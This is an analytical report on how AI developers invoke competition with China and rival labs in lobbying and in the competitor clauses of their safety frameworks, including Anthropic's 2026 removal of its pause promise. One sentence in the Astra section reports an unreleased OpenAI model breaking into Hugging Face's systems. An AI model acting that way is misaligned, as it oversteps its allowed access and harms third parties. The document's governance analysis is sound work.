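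| Request | Who made it | How rivalry supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal rules that override state AI laws | OpenAI and Google | A patchwork of state rules would slow American developers |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted works | OpenAI and Google | Chinese developers will train on such works anyway |
| Tighter controls on chip exports | Anthropic | China is short of advanced chips and needs them to catch up |
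| Export rules that burden American sellers less | Google | Other countries should build on American technology |
| Government testing for national security risks | Anthropic, and OpenAI as a voluntary partnership | The government needs to know what both American and foreign models can do |

On copyright, OpenAI made the most direct use of China as an argument. It wrote in its submission that there was "little doubt" that Chinese developers would have unfettered access to data, including copyrighted data. Senator Marsha Blackburn quoted this to Altman in her written questions after the 2025 hearing and asked whether he wanted America to treat intellectual property more as China does. OpenAI did not mention China in its reply. It defended fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission, as a long-standing part of the law that had served the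 country well.

The fair use argument is separate from the argument about competition with China. If training on copyrighted books is already fair use, it is legal whatever Chinese companies do. If it is not, China's behaviour might be a reason for Congress to change the law, but it would not show that authors should go unpaid. Congress could instead subsidise licences, which would give American developers access to the books and still pay authors.

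The same premise led to nearly opposite recommendations on exports. In its final days, the Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule", which limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Anthropic wanted to keep the rule and tighten parts of it so that fewer chips reached China through other countries. At the May hearing, Altman welcomed Trump's decision to scrap the rule and said the goal should be "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion", though he accepted that some constraints would remain. Smith argued that whoever spread their technology most widely would win, and wanted to drop the limits on quantity but keep security standards for data centres.

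This disagreement is partly about facts. If a lack of chips is holding back Chinese AI, leaks through third countries matter a great deal. But if the contest is for customers in the rest of the world, export limits could send those customers to Chinese suppliers. A company that says only that America must stay ahead hasn't explained which of these it believes, and the rivalry alone is no reason to prefer one over the other.

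The companies came closest to agreeing on testing. Anthropic treated the government's ability to examine models as a national security measure in its own right. OpenAI's submission still asked for safety testing, but cooperation with federal testers had become voluntary, and companies that took part would get relief from state laws in return.

### The fight over California's laws

OpenAI used national competition as an argument against a safety bill months before Trump returned to office or DeepSeek released R1. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and made them liable in some cases for catastrophic harm their models caused. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, to oppose it. The company argued that the federal government rather than the states should regulate frontier AI because it affected national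 security and American competitiveness. It also warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

The first reason is about who should regulate, and a company could hold it while still wanting a federal licensing agency. The second is commercial and local, since a company that moves from California to Texas is still American. The California legislature passed SB 1047 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, though Cruz told the 2025 hearing that it had been "overwhelmingly defeated".

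Anthropic also retreated from its earlier position in its letters on the same bill. In July 2024, a year after Amodei had asked the Senate for mandatory tests before release, Anthropic asked California to cut back the parts of SB 1047 that let the state enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred. It preferred to hold companies responsible for catastrophes that their safety plans should have prevented. Its main reason was that the science of AI safety was too new for detailed rules. Amodei had raised the same problem in 2023, but as a reason to fund better tests. After lawmakers amended the bill, he wrote to Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but did not fully endorse it.

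The two companies disagreed again over SB 53, a narrower California bill that relied mainly on disclosure. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI compared the contest with China to the space race, and suggested that the space race would have been much harder to win if state rules had held back California's aerospace industry. It asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or agreed to testing with the federal government. OpenAI proposed this use of the European code three months after Altman had joked to senators about features that the company could not yet launch in Europe.

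Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, shortly before Newsom signed it. Like OpenAI, it said it would prefer a federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but it argued that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for Washington. For the same reason, it had opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected that July. Both companies said America needed to lead, but they disagreed about whether California should act while there were no national rules.

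## When did safety frameworks begin to depend on what rivals do?

Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published a framework under which the company's safety obligations could loosen because of what a competitor did. METR had proposed such an exception in 2023, and Anthropic's first policy had one for emergencies such as a rogue state acting recklessly. The new exceptions covered a more likely event, in which a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

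Safety frameworks that depend on what rivals do rest on the idea of marginal risk, the danger a company adds to the existing danger. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from one company's model, a second model that gives the same help may add little danger. Anthropic ruled out this reasoning in 2023 by measuring the risk from its models against a world without other companies' language models.

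### OpenAI's four conditions

The most detailed competitor clause is in the second edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. The framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if, for example, it could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a High model. A model reaches Critical if it could create a new kind of threat, and it needs safeguards even during development.

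The clause allows OpenAI to "adjust" the safeguards it requires if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. In context, "adjust" can only mean lower. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only models that rivals release, but the framework also covers models they have built but not released.

OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, but the framework sets no standard of proof. OpenAI could test a released model directly. For an unreleased one, it would have to rely on whatever the rival had published or someone had leaked, and a company that hasn't described its safeguards may still have them.

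OpenAI must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Outsiders could check this more easily than anything else in the clause, although OpenAI set no deadline and did not specify how much it would disclose.

OpenAI must then assess that lowering its safeguards would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". This is the hardest condition to apply. If a rival released a model that gave dangerous biological advice, relaxing ChatGPT's refusals might add little danger, because a determined attacker could already use the rival's model. But the rival might fix its model a month later, and ChatGPT might reach people who would never have looked for the alternative. Two honest assessors could therefore disagree about how much risk the change would add.

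Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support its claim that they are. It said this was to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety." The condition limits a race between two companies, since neither can have weaker safeguards than the other. It does much less if a third company has almost no safeguards, because both could then weaken theirs until they were only slightly better than the third's.

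OpenAI itself judges whether the four conditions are met. As in the first framework, the Safety Advisory Group only advises, and the board can reverse the leadership's decisions. The leadership, here meaning the chief executive or someone they choose, also appoints the group's members. The group can choose whether to ask outside experts for an opinion.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without OpenAI invoking the clause. When the advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including how well other companies have protected similar models. None of the four conditions applies to this judgement, so OpenAI would not have to announce that a rival's weak safeguards had influenced the decision. Deciding that a model meets a requirement is different from lowering the requirement, but outsiders would struggle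 to tell which OpenAI had done, because it requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk without setting a numerical threshold.

A rival's release has less influence over whether OpenAI counts a model as dangerous. For the High biological threshold, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. A model can therefore cross that threshold even if competitors already sell equally capable models.

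### What else changed in April 2025

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, one of the four risk categories in its first framework. The company now limited the framework to harms that were immediate or impossible to remedy, and that were on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It would instead handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

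OpenAI moved two other dangers to a list of "Research Categories", which it would study without setting thresholds. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons because much of the knowledge needed is classified and the materials are hard to get. It also moved a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, saying it did not yet understand well enough how this ability could lead to severe harm.

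It also dropped the scorecard that had decided which models it could release. It now considered rerunning capability tests with a model's safeguards switched on to be a flawed method. There is a good technical reason for this: a model that refuses the test questions will score low even if a skilled attacker could get round its refusals. But the new criterion, whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, leaves more to judgement.

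Models that OpenAI fine-tunes (trains further for a particular purpose) will "ordinarily" need no additional safety measures if the original model was below the High threshold, unless OpenAI has reason to believe that the model's abilities have grown significantly. This avoids a lot of repeated testing, but testing is also one of the main ways to discover that a model's abilities have grown.

Some changes made the policy stricter or clearer. OpenAI promised a written report on the safeguards for models that crossed a threshold, and made AI's ability to speed up AI research a separate tracked category. It also said it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards.

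OpenAI gave four reasons for the new edition: stronger models would need safeguards that took more planning, more frequent releases required tests that could keep up, the field was changing quickly, and everyone had more experience. Only the third has much to do with rivals. OpenAI wrote that a "growing number of labs" were making frontier models, but concluded that labs should share their thinking and contribute to common safety work. The second reason could reflect commercial pressure to release sooner, and The Decoder noted that the new edition followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. OpenAI itself attributed the more frequent releases to new training methods, which let it improve models more often and with less training.

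None of the reasons mentions China or American leadership, although a month earlier OpenAI had used competition with China as an argument throughout its submission to the White House. The framework mentions the US government mainly as a source of expertise. The competitor clause is about commercial competition, since a careless developer in either China or California could trigger it.

### What the critics said

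Fortune (2025) reported criticism of both the competitor clause and the decision on persuasion. Critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The complaint about persuasion was that OpenAI had made testing whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy voluntary.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and had left this off its list of changes. None of the twelve entries on the list covers it. Dropping the requirement is defensible where fine-tuning is minor, but leaving the change off the list is harder to defend, because the Seoul commitments required companies to publish changes to their approach and the reasons for them.

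Coggins, Saeri, Daniell and colleagues made a broader criticism in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025). The framework's rules give that title some support. They require safeguards for High models, but also let the chief executive make "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". So nothing in the document can force OpenAI to withhold a model if its chief executive and board want to release it. The framework may still have some effect, because employees can report violations through a formal channel and a published rule makes it easier for outsiders to notice when a company breaks it.

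OpenAI answers the charge of racing to the bottom with the clause's conditions, especially the promises to announce any adjustment and to stay more protective than the rival. These conditions make the clause narrower than it sounds in the line Fortune quoted, "we may adjust our requirements", and narrower than what Google DeepMind had published ten weeks earlier.

### Google DeepMind's changing wording

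In the second version of its framework, dated 4 February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This caveat applied to the whole framework. The company did not specify what would trigger it, or promise to tell anyone if it invoked the caveat.

Version 3.0 followed in September 2025. Google DeepMind described it as a more detailed account of how the company assesses risks and decides which are acceptable. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, no longer has the general warning in its introduction. Google DeepMind still argues there that some measures protect society only if "all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection", but the parts that let rivals influence what the company does are now in the rules for specific decisions.

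One of these is about releasing models. When a model could help people cause severe harm, Google DeepMind may consider what similar models are already public and how well their developers have protected them. It reasons that if those models are equally capable and have few safeguards, the risk added by its own release "is likely low". This is close to OpenAI's clause, but Google DeepMind doesn't have to announce that it has made the comparison or stay more protective than the other developer.

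The other concerns the security of model weights. For each critical level, Google DeepMind recommends a degree of protection based on a scale from RAND, a research organisation. It can accept less if its security matches or exceeds what other companies apply to similar models. This is a weaker condition than OpenAI's, which requires it to do better than the careless rival. Google DeepMind can also accept less protection if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights publicly outweigh the risks.

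The argument from marginal risk is more convincing for security than for release. A thief who cannot steal Google's model may steal an equally good one from a company with weaker security, so expensive security at Google alone may not keep the capability from criminals. But the argument fails if Google's model is the most capable, because then its weights are the ones worth stealing, and another company's poor security is no reason for Google to spend less on its own.

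Google DeepMind's most extreme threshold is a model that could fully replace a team of its researchers at a similar cost. The company recommends much stronger security for such a model but emphasises that the whole field must adopt it. Its listed considerations for releasing a model with these research abilities do not include rivals' models, although it can still compare its security with theirs. Rivals' weak safeguards therefore have less influence on its decisions in this area, where it thinks an uncontrolled model could be catastrophic.

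Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework describes foreign states as possible thieves and attackers, much as the first frameworks did. The company calls the safety of frontier models a "global public good" and weighs the benefits of stronger security against lost innovation, but it does not argue that the United States must win.

Version 3.1 also made some rules stricter. Google DeepMind added "tracked" levels, which cover significant dangers below the critical ones, and raised the recommended security for models that could help people cause severe harm. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, is favourable overall but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement and its limited accountability to outsiders. The comparison with rivals makes these weaknesses a bigger problem, because Google DeepMind itself judges which models are similar and how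 weak their safeguards are.

### Meta's appeal to American leadership

Meta, which has released the weights of many of its models, published its first framework on 3 February 2025. Of the companies compared here, it appealed most directly to national rivalry, though in the announcement rather than the policy. *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), the announcement, calls open-source AI "essential for cementing America's position as a leader" in innovation, economic growth and national security, and argues that a balanced approach to risk will keep American AI development competitive. The claim about leadership supports releasing weights, the practice that makes safeguards easiest to remove.

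Rivals could affect what the first framework required, even though it had no explicit competitor clause. Meta (2025) promised to stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" a route to catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk. Meta defined this to mean that the threat "would not occur without this particular model", so it would not have to stop if a competitor's model could enable the same threat. It would still have to hold back a model that gave attackers significant help until it had reduced the risk.

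Meta's glossary also defined frontier AI as models that exceeded the most advanced ones available. Under a literal reading, the policy would not have covered any models from a company that was behind its competitors. Elsewhere in the document, Meta included models that only matched the most advanced, so the definition may have been careless drafting rather than a deliberate loophole.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced this policy in April 2026 and removed much of the dependence on rivals. The main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, so a model can fail even when other models would help just as much. Meta also compares the danger with what people could do without any general-purpose AI. In the first version, the comparison was with "existing tools and resources", which could include a competitor's model. The new policy covers any model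 trained with more than a set amount of computing power, regardless of how it compares with other models.

In the same revision, Meta changed its instruction for the most dangerous models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The obligation changed less than the wording did, because the first policy had also allowed development to resume once Meta found adequate safeguards. The second allows it only when the safeguards are in place and Meta has checked them.

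Neither the 2026 framework nor its list of changes mentions American leadership, but Mark Zuckerberg continued to argue for it elsewhere. In an August 2026 essay, he wrote that American open-source models should be the best in the world and called for removing hurdles that made it harder for them to compete (Fortune, 2026). The essay accompanied the release of Meta's Muse Glimmer model and was part of a media campaign about Chinese rivals.

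### xAI

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has no competitor clause. Under its current framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) will develop or release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it does not list rivals' safeguards among the reasons to accept more risk. It borrows much of its vocabulary from the European Union's code of practice for AI. National security appears as something that a misused model might damage, and foreign states as possible attackers or thieves.

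China comes up only indirectly. xAI promises to protect its models against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, and cites a paper from the Chinese lab DeepSeek to show how well distillation works. The protection could keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it also protects xAI's business from imitators in any country.

xAI's framework is too vague. In August 2025, the company wrote that it would outline "quantitative thresholds" for managing risks (xAI, 2025). The June 2026 version refers to benchmarks and risk tiers but doesn't specify what score would make a model unacceptable, so xAI has little need for a clause that lets it change its limits.

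### Has any company used its clause?

No company appears to have announced that it was lowering its safeguards because of a rival. The best opportunity so far for such an announcement came in August and September 2026, when OpenAI prepared to release GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

On 7 August, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's actions during training and testing. It had also paused some training for two weeks after another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026),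 which describes how Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack.

OpenAI released the model two days later. It justified the release by saying that Astra's own safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities and warned that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Neither those two posts nor the release-day summary, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), mentions the competitor clause or a rival's release.

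This is good evidence that OpenAI did not invoke the clause, because it would have had to acknowledge doing so publicly. It is weaker evidence about whether rivals' models affected the advisory group's ordinary judgement of baseline risk, which OpenAI does not have to disclose. Google DeepMind could also have relied on a comparison with other models without outsiders knowing.

The Seoul commitments don't settle whether these clauses are permissible. Because each signatory sets its own risk thresholds, it can write a comparison with rivals into them and still claim to have kept its promise. After adopting its clause, OpenAI told the Senate that it remained committed to the Seoul promises.

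### The clauses compared

The table shows each company's most recent framework, except for Anthropic's. For Anthropic, it shows the October 2024 clause, which the company replaced in February 2026. OpenAI's entry may also change, since the company was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

| Company | Date | Trigger | Effect | Duty to disclose | Company or state? |
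|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | May lower its required safeguards but must stay more protective than the rival | Must announce the change and share supporting information | Company |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | Similar models have weaker safeguards or security | May treat its own release as less risky, or accept lower security | Aims to tell governments if a model poses a material, unmitigated danger to the public | Company |
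| Meta | April 2026 | No explicit clause | None | Publishes a risk report for each major release | Neither |
| xAI | June 2026 | No explicit clause | None | Reports serious incidents where the law requires it | Neither |
| Anthropic | October 2024 | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangers the world | Might lower its required safeguards | Would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | Company |

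## Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its RSP, which removed the promise to pause and the competitor clause that had qualified it since October 2024. Anthropic's main explanation was that the world may end up less safe if one careful company stops while others carry on.

### The promise from 2023 to early 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised, in bold type, to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its ability to build stronger models "outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". In an emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly, Anthropic would loosen its rules only if AI could help with the defence, and only after consulting governments. A merely careless rival company would hardly have counted as such an emergency.

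The board could also change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external oversight body. Anthropic expected most such changes to be incremental, such as adding a safety level or adjusting a test.

Anthropic made the promise more flexible in October 2024. Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But if the safeguards were late, Anthropic could first try interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of a model's answers or moving its weights to an isolated network. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights, and pause training on equally capable models until its security was ready. It expected to need these stronger restrictions only rarely.

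The clause about rivals was in a footnote to the rule on how the board approves changes. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a dangerous rival lacked them. This relied on the marginal-risk reasoning that the company had rejected in 2023. The clause also replaced the duty to consult governments with a promise to press the US government for regulation.

The next two revisions left this arrangement in place. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (March 2025) repeated the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards. But it dropped a promise to define each safety level before building models that needed the level below. Anthropic had used that promise to answer the objection that the higher levels were undefined. Version 2.2, from May 2025, kept the footnote about rivals word for word and narrowed the protection required against insiders.

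The policy's most serious test came that same month, when Anthropic could no longer show that its newest model was too weak to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 safeguards without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. Because the safeguards were ready, it did not need to pause.

The next threshold, fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, was harder to manage. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but admitted that ruling it out had become increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. At higher levels, the company would have needed security that it did not believe it could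 achieve alone.

### What replaced it

Anthropic blamed a "collective action problem" in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The total risk from AI depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused development to build safeguards while the rest continued without them, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

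Anthropic also wrote that its previous policy had required acceptable levels of risk "without regard to" whether other developers did the same. That is a fair description of the 2023 policy, apart from its emergency exception, but not of the policy Anthropic was replacing, which since October 2024 had let it lower its safeguards because of a rival.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most for models that could dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any company with such a model make a strong argument that nobody could use it to cause a catastrophe, not even attackers backed by the most capable states or malicious insiders as senior as the chief executive. The company should also be able to argue that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself.

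Anthropic's own plan for such a model lists work it will do rather than a level of safety it will reach. It will fund ambitious security research, keep logs of all its critical AI development, test its models' behaviour, improve its attacks on its own safeguards, and publish the findings with an outside review. It wrote that it could not "unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced.

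Anthropic made a firmer promise about the danger it already faced, a model that helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against this. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an assessment by two researchers at the AI governance group GovAI, emphasises that Anthropic weakened none of its existing safeguards but changed the starting point for future ones. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong requirements and could lower them if competitors did less. Under the new one, it begins with weaker requirements and raises them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

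Two new kinds of document serve some of the purposes of the old rules. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making sure that models behave as intended). Anthropic says these are public goals rather than "hard commitments" and grades its own progress. It says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot meet it. By 2 April it had met two goals by launching its security research projects and finishing an internal report on how keeping data for longer or shorter periods could improve its safeguards. Harder goals will be a better test, such as finding more ways around its own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them.

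Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes what Anthropic's models can do, how people might misuse them, how well the safeguards work and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The reports include some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model could dramatically speed up research and the company has removed so much from the public version of the report that readers could not judge its conclusions.

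The reports must now also cover rivals in some cases. If Anthropic decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but continues partly because other companies would pose that risk anyway, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and seek regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. This is a stronger internal check than the 2024 footnote had, but it applies to a decision to continue, whereas the original policy required the company to stop.

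### When must Anthropic still delay?

Appendix A of version 3.0 describes three situations in which competitors' behaviour creates an obligation for Anthropic. Two of them involve "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those able to compress into one year what would be two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace.

| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
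|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | Make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, until it can make the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Reduce risk at least as much as they do | Yes, until it does |
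| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

In a hypothetical case, a less careful rival finishes a highly capable model in March, and Anthropic expects to finish its own in May. Anthropic's safeguards are better, but neither company can make a strong argument that its model is safe.

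Nothing in Appendix A stops Anthropic from releasing its model in May. The duty of a leader does not apply because Anthropic is behind, and the duty to match careful competitors does not apply because at least one competitor is careless. The rival has no better safeguard for Anthropic to copy, and copying one would not require a delay anyway.

Adding a third company with excellent safeguards to the example would not create a duty to delay, because Anthropic has to match its competitors only if all of them are careful. Putting Anthropic two months ahead would not create one either, because the leader's duty ends if a rival will "soon" have such a model.

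Uncertainty also tends to favour continuing over waiting. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often have to judge which situation it is in without enough information. But it has no duty to wait unless it has strong evidence that a rival is careful, and it doesn't have that evidence if it doesn't know how careful the rival is.

Earlier versions of the policy would have produced a different result in May:

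| Version | What Anthropic would have to do |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause until its safeguards were ready, unless the rival's behaviour amounted to an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Pause if interim measures failed, or lower its required safeguards while acknowledging the overall danger and pressing the US government to act |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Explain the risk and its reasons for continuing, with no duty to delay |
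| 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | The same, although the text now makes clear that Anthropic may choose to pause |

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and is one of the new policy's most detailed critics, points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic has also become willing to reach a dangerous threshold first. Under the 2024 footnote, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if another developer was seriously endangering the world. Version 3.0 drops that condition, so Anthropic can continue as long as it lacks proof that its rivals are careful.

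### The reasons Anthropic gave

In its announcement, Anthropic listed three difficulties with the old policy: ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could build alone. These difficulties don't all support the same change.

Anthropic had expected its tests to show fairly clearly when a model became dangerous. In biology, its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.

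Anthropic concluded that this uncertainty made it hard to persuade other developers and governments to act. That is a good reason to stop expecting a threshold to prompt a wider response, but a weaker reason for the company to drop a promise about its own behaviour, because its policy already had a rule for uncertainty. Since 2024, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. It took this precaution in May 2025, at what it called reasonable cost.

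Anthropic wrote that governments had moved slowly and that policy had "shifted toward prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth". It had hoped that governments would be ready to coordinate the most demanding safeguards, but they were not, so the company expected to be on its own.

The security problem is partly technical. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that its highest standard, Security Level 5, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. That level is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. But for models that could dramatically accelerate research, Anthropic recommends that the industry meet roughly Security Level 4, one step lower, and the RAND quotation does not show that this level is impossible. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, made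 the more relevant claim that Anthropic could not protect its weights from state-backed attackers within the next two years or so unless it slowed down drastically, perhaps for years.

Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not build a safeguard in time. The difficulty of building one is a reason to continue only if pausing while competitors carried on would do more harm than good, so this argument also depends on the collective action problem.

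Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made that case most bluntly. He told TIME, in an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that the company was making a U-turn and argued that if others were going ahead, Anthropic could continue without adding any risk. That claim goes further than the 2024 footnote, which called the added risk small, and it would be hard to defend if Anthropic's model were the most capable one available.

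### Was the problem China or other companies?

Version 3.0 does not mention China, although rivalry with China was becoming more prominent in Washington. Anthropic wrote about "competitors" and "other AI developers", and its argument applies equally to a careless rival in the United States. The policy describes countries as possible backers of theft and misuse, and as regulators that should harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. The emergency exception of 2023 had mentioned a rogue state, but Anthropic had since replaced it with a footnote about any "actor in the frontier AI ecosystem".

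Karnofsky also believed some developers not far behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity, though he declined to name them. Some could be Chinese, but his argument does not depend on that.

National rivalry is more plausible as an indirect influence. Anthropic complained that policy now favoured competitiveness, and the government had justified lighter rules by the need to beat China. A federal law could have solved much of the collective action problem among American companies by making them all build the same safeguards. If arguments about China helped prevent such a law, they also helped create the conditions that Anthropic cited. The company did not make this connection, and a federal law would still have left Chinese developers free to continue.

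Karnofsky gave politics less weight than the company did in its announcement. He described the rewrite mainly as a correction of design flaws. He had concluded some time earlier that sufficient regulation was unlikely, so that conclusion did not prompt the rewrite. He and the company may both be sincere, since people can support the same decision for different reasons, but their different explanations make it harder to treat the political climate as the cause.

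### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic did drop its promise to pause, and that people had relied on that promise. He also thinks the company was right to admit in advance that it would not keep the promise. In his view, Anthropic now has no commitments about when to release a model, only statements of intent.

The best evidence that Anthropic broke a promise is what its staff had told people. In an earlier exchange, a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, answered that the conditions were very clear and quoted the sentence in bold type. After version 3.0, he said he had been explaining what the conditions were, not promising that they would never change. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy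 bound the company. Habryka nevertheless thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should not have published such a policy.

Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded much of this. He thought Hubinger's comment was a poor example, but agreed that the company's text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound far more rigid than they proved to be. He called this poor judgement that deserved criticism. Because Thomas works at Anthropic, his admission is stronger evidence than its critics' recollections.

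Thomas was answering Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the researcher who had warned about race rhetoric in 2018. Ó hÉigeartaigh asked when Anthropic had decided that the commitments depended on favourable conditions, and said the company had used them to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more open to regulation. Thomas replied that there had been no single moment of decision, but that discussion of something like version 3.0 had been widely visible to staff as early as January 2025. Two months later Anthropic published version 2.1, which still opened with the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards. For about a year, the public policy contained a firmer promise than the one some staff were discussing.

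Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. The board approved the change and Anthropic published it, so the company appears to have followed the written procedure. But readers of the 2023 version had good reason not to expect the change. That version described most future changes as incremental and mentioned "a substantial loosening" only in connection with an extreme emergency, and Anthropic did not say in 2026 that such an emergency existed.

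### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea of these policies, joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. He took much of the responsibility for the rewrite and said he had pushed for it for about a year. He said the policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, give regulators practices to copy and build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He regretted that the first RSP had given such a strong impression of a unilateral promise.

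He objected to binding commitments partly because companies have to write them before they understand the problem. A rule that looks sensible in 2023 can lead a company to put money and staff into the wrong safeguard in 2026, and employees who find the rule unreasonable may satisfy its wording while ignoring its purpose. He also thought that pausing alone in the current climate would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals attract money and staff. He left open the possibility of a pause in other circumstances, but doubted that anyone could define them well enough in advance to promise one.

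Karnofsky's most interesting argument is that a company may describe a danger more candidly when it has less to lose by admitting it. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to stop work, at enormous cost, if it decided that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he had felt pressure to find that models were below the thresholds or that safeguards were on track.

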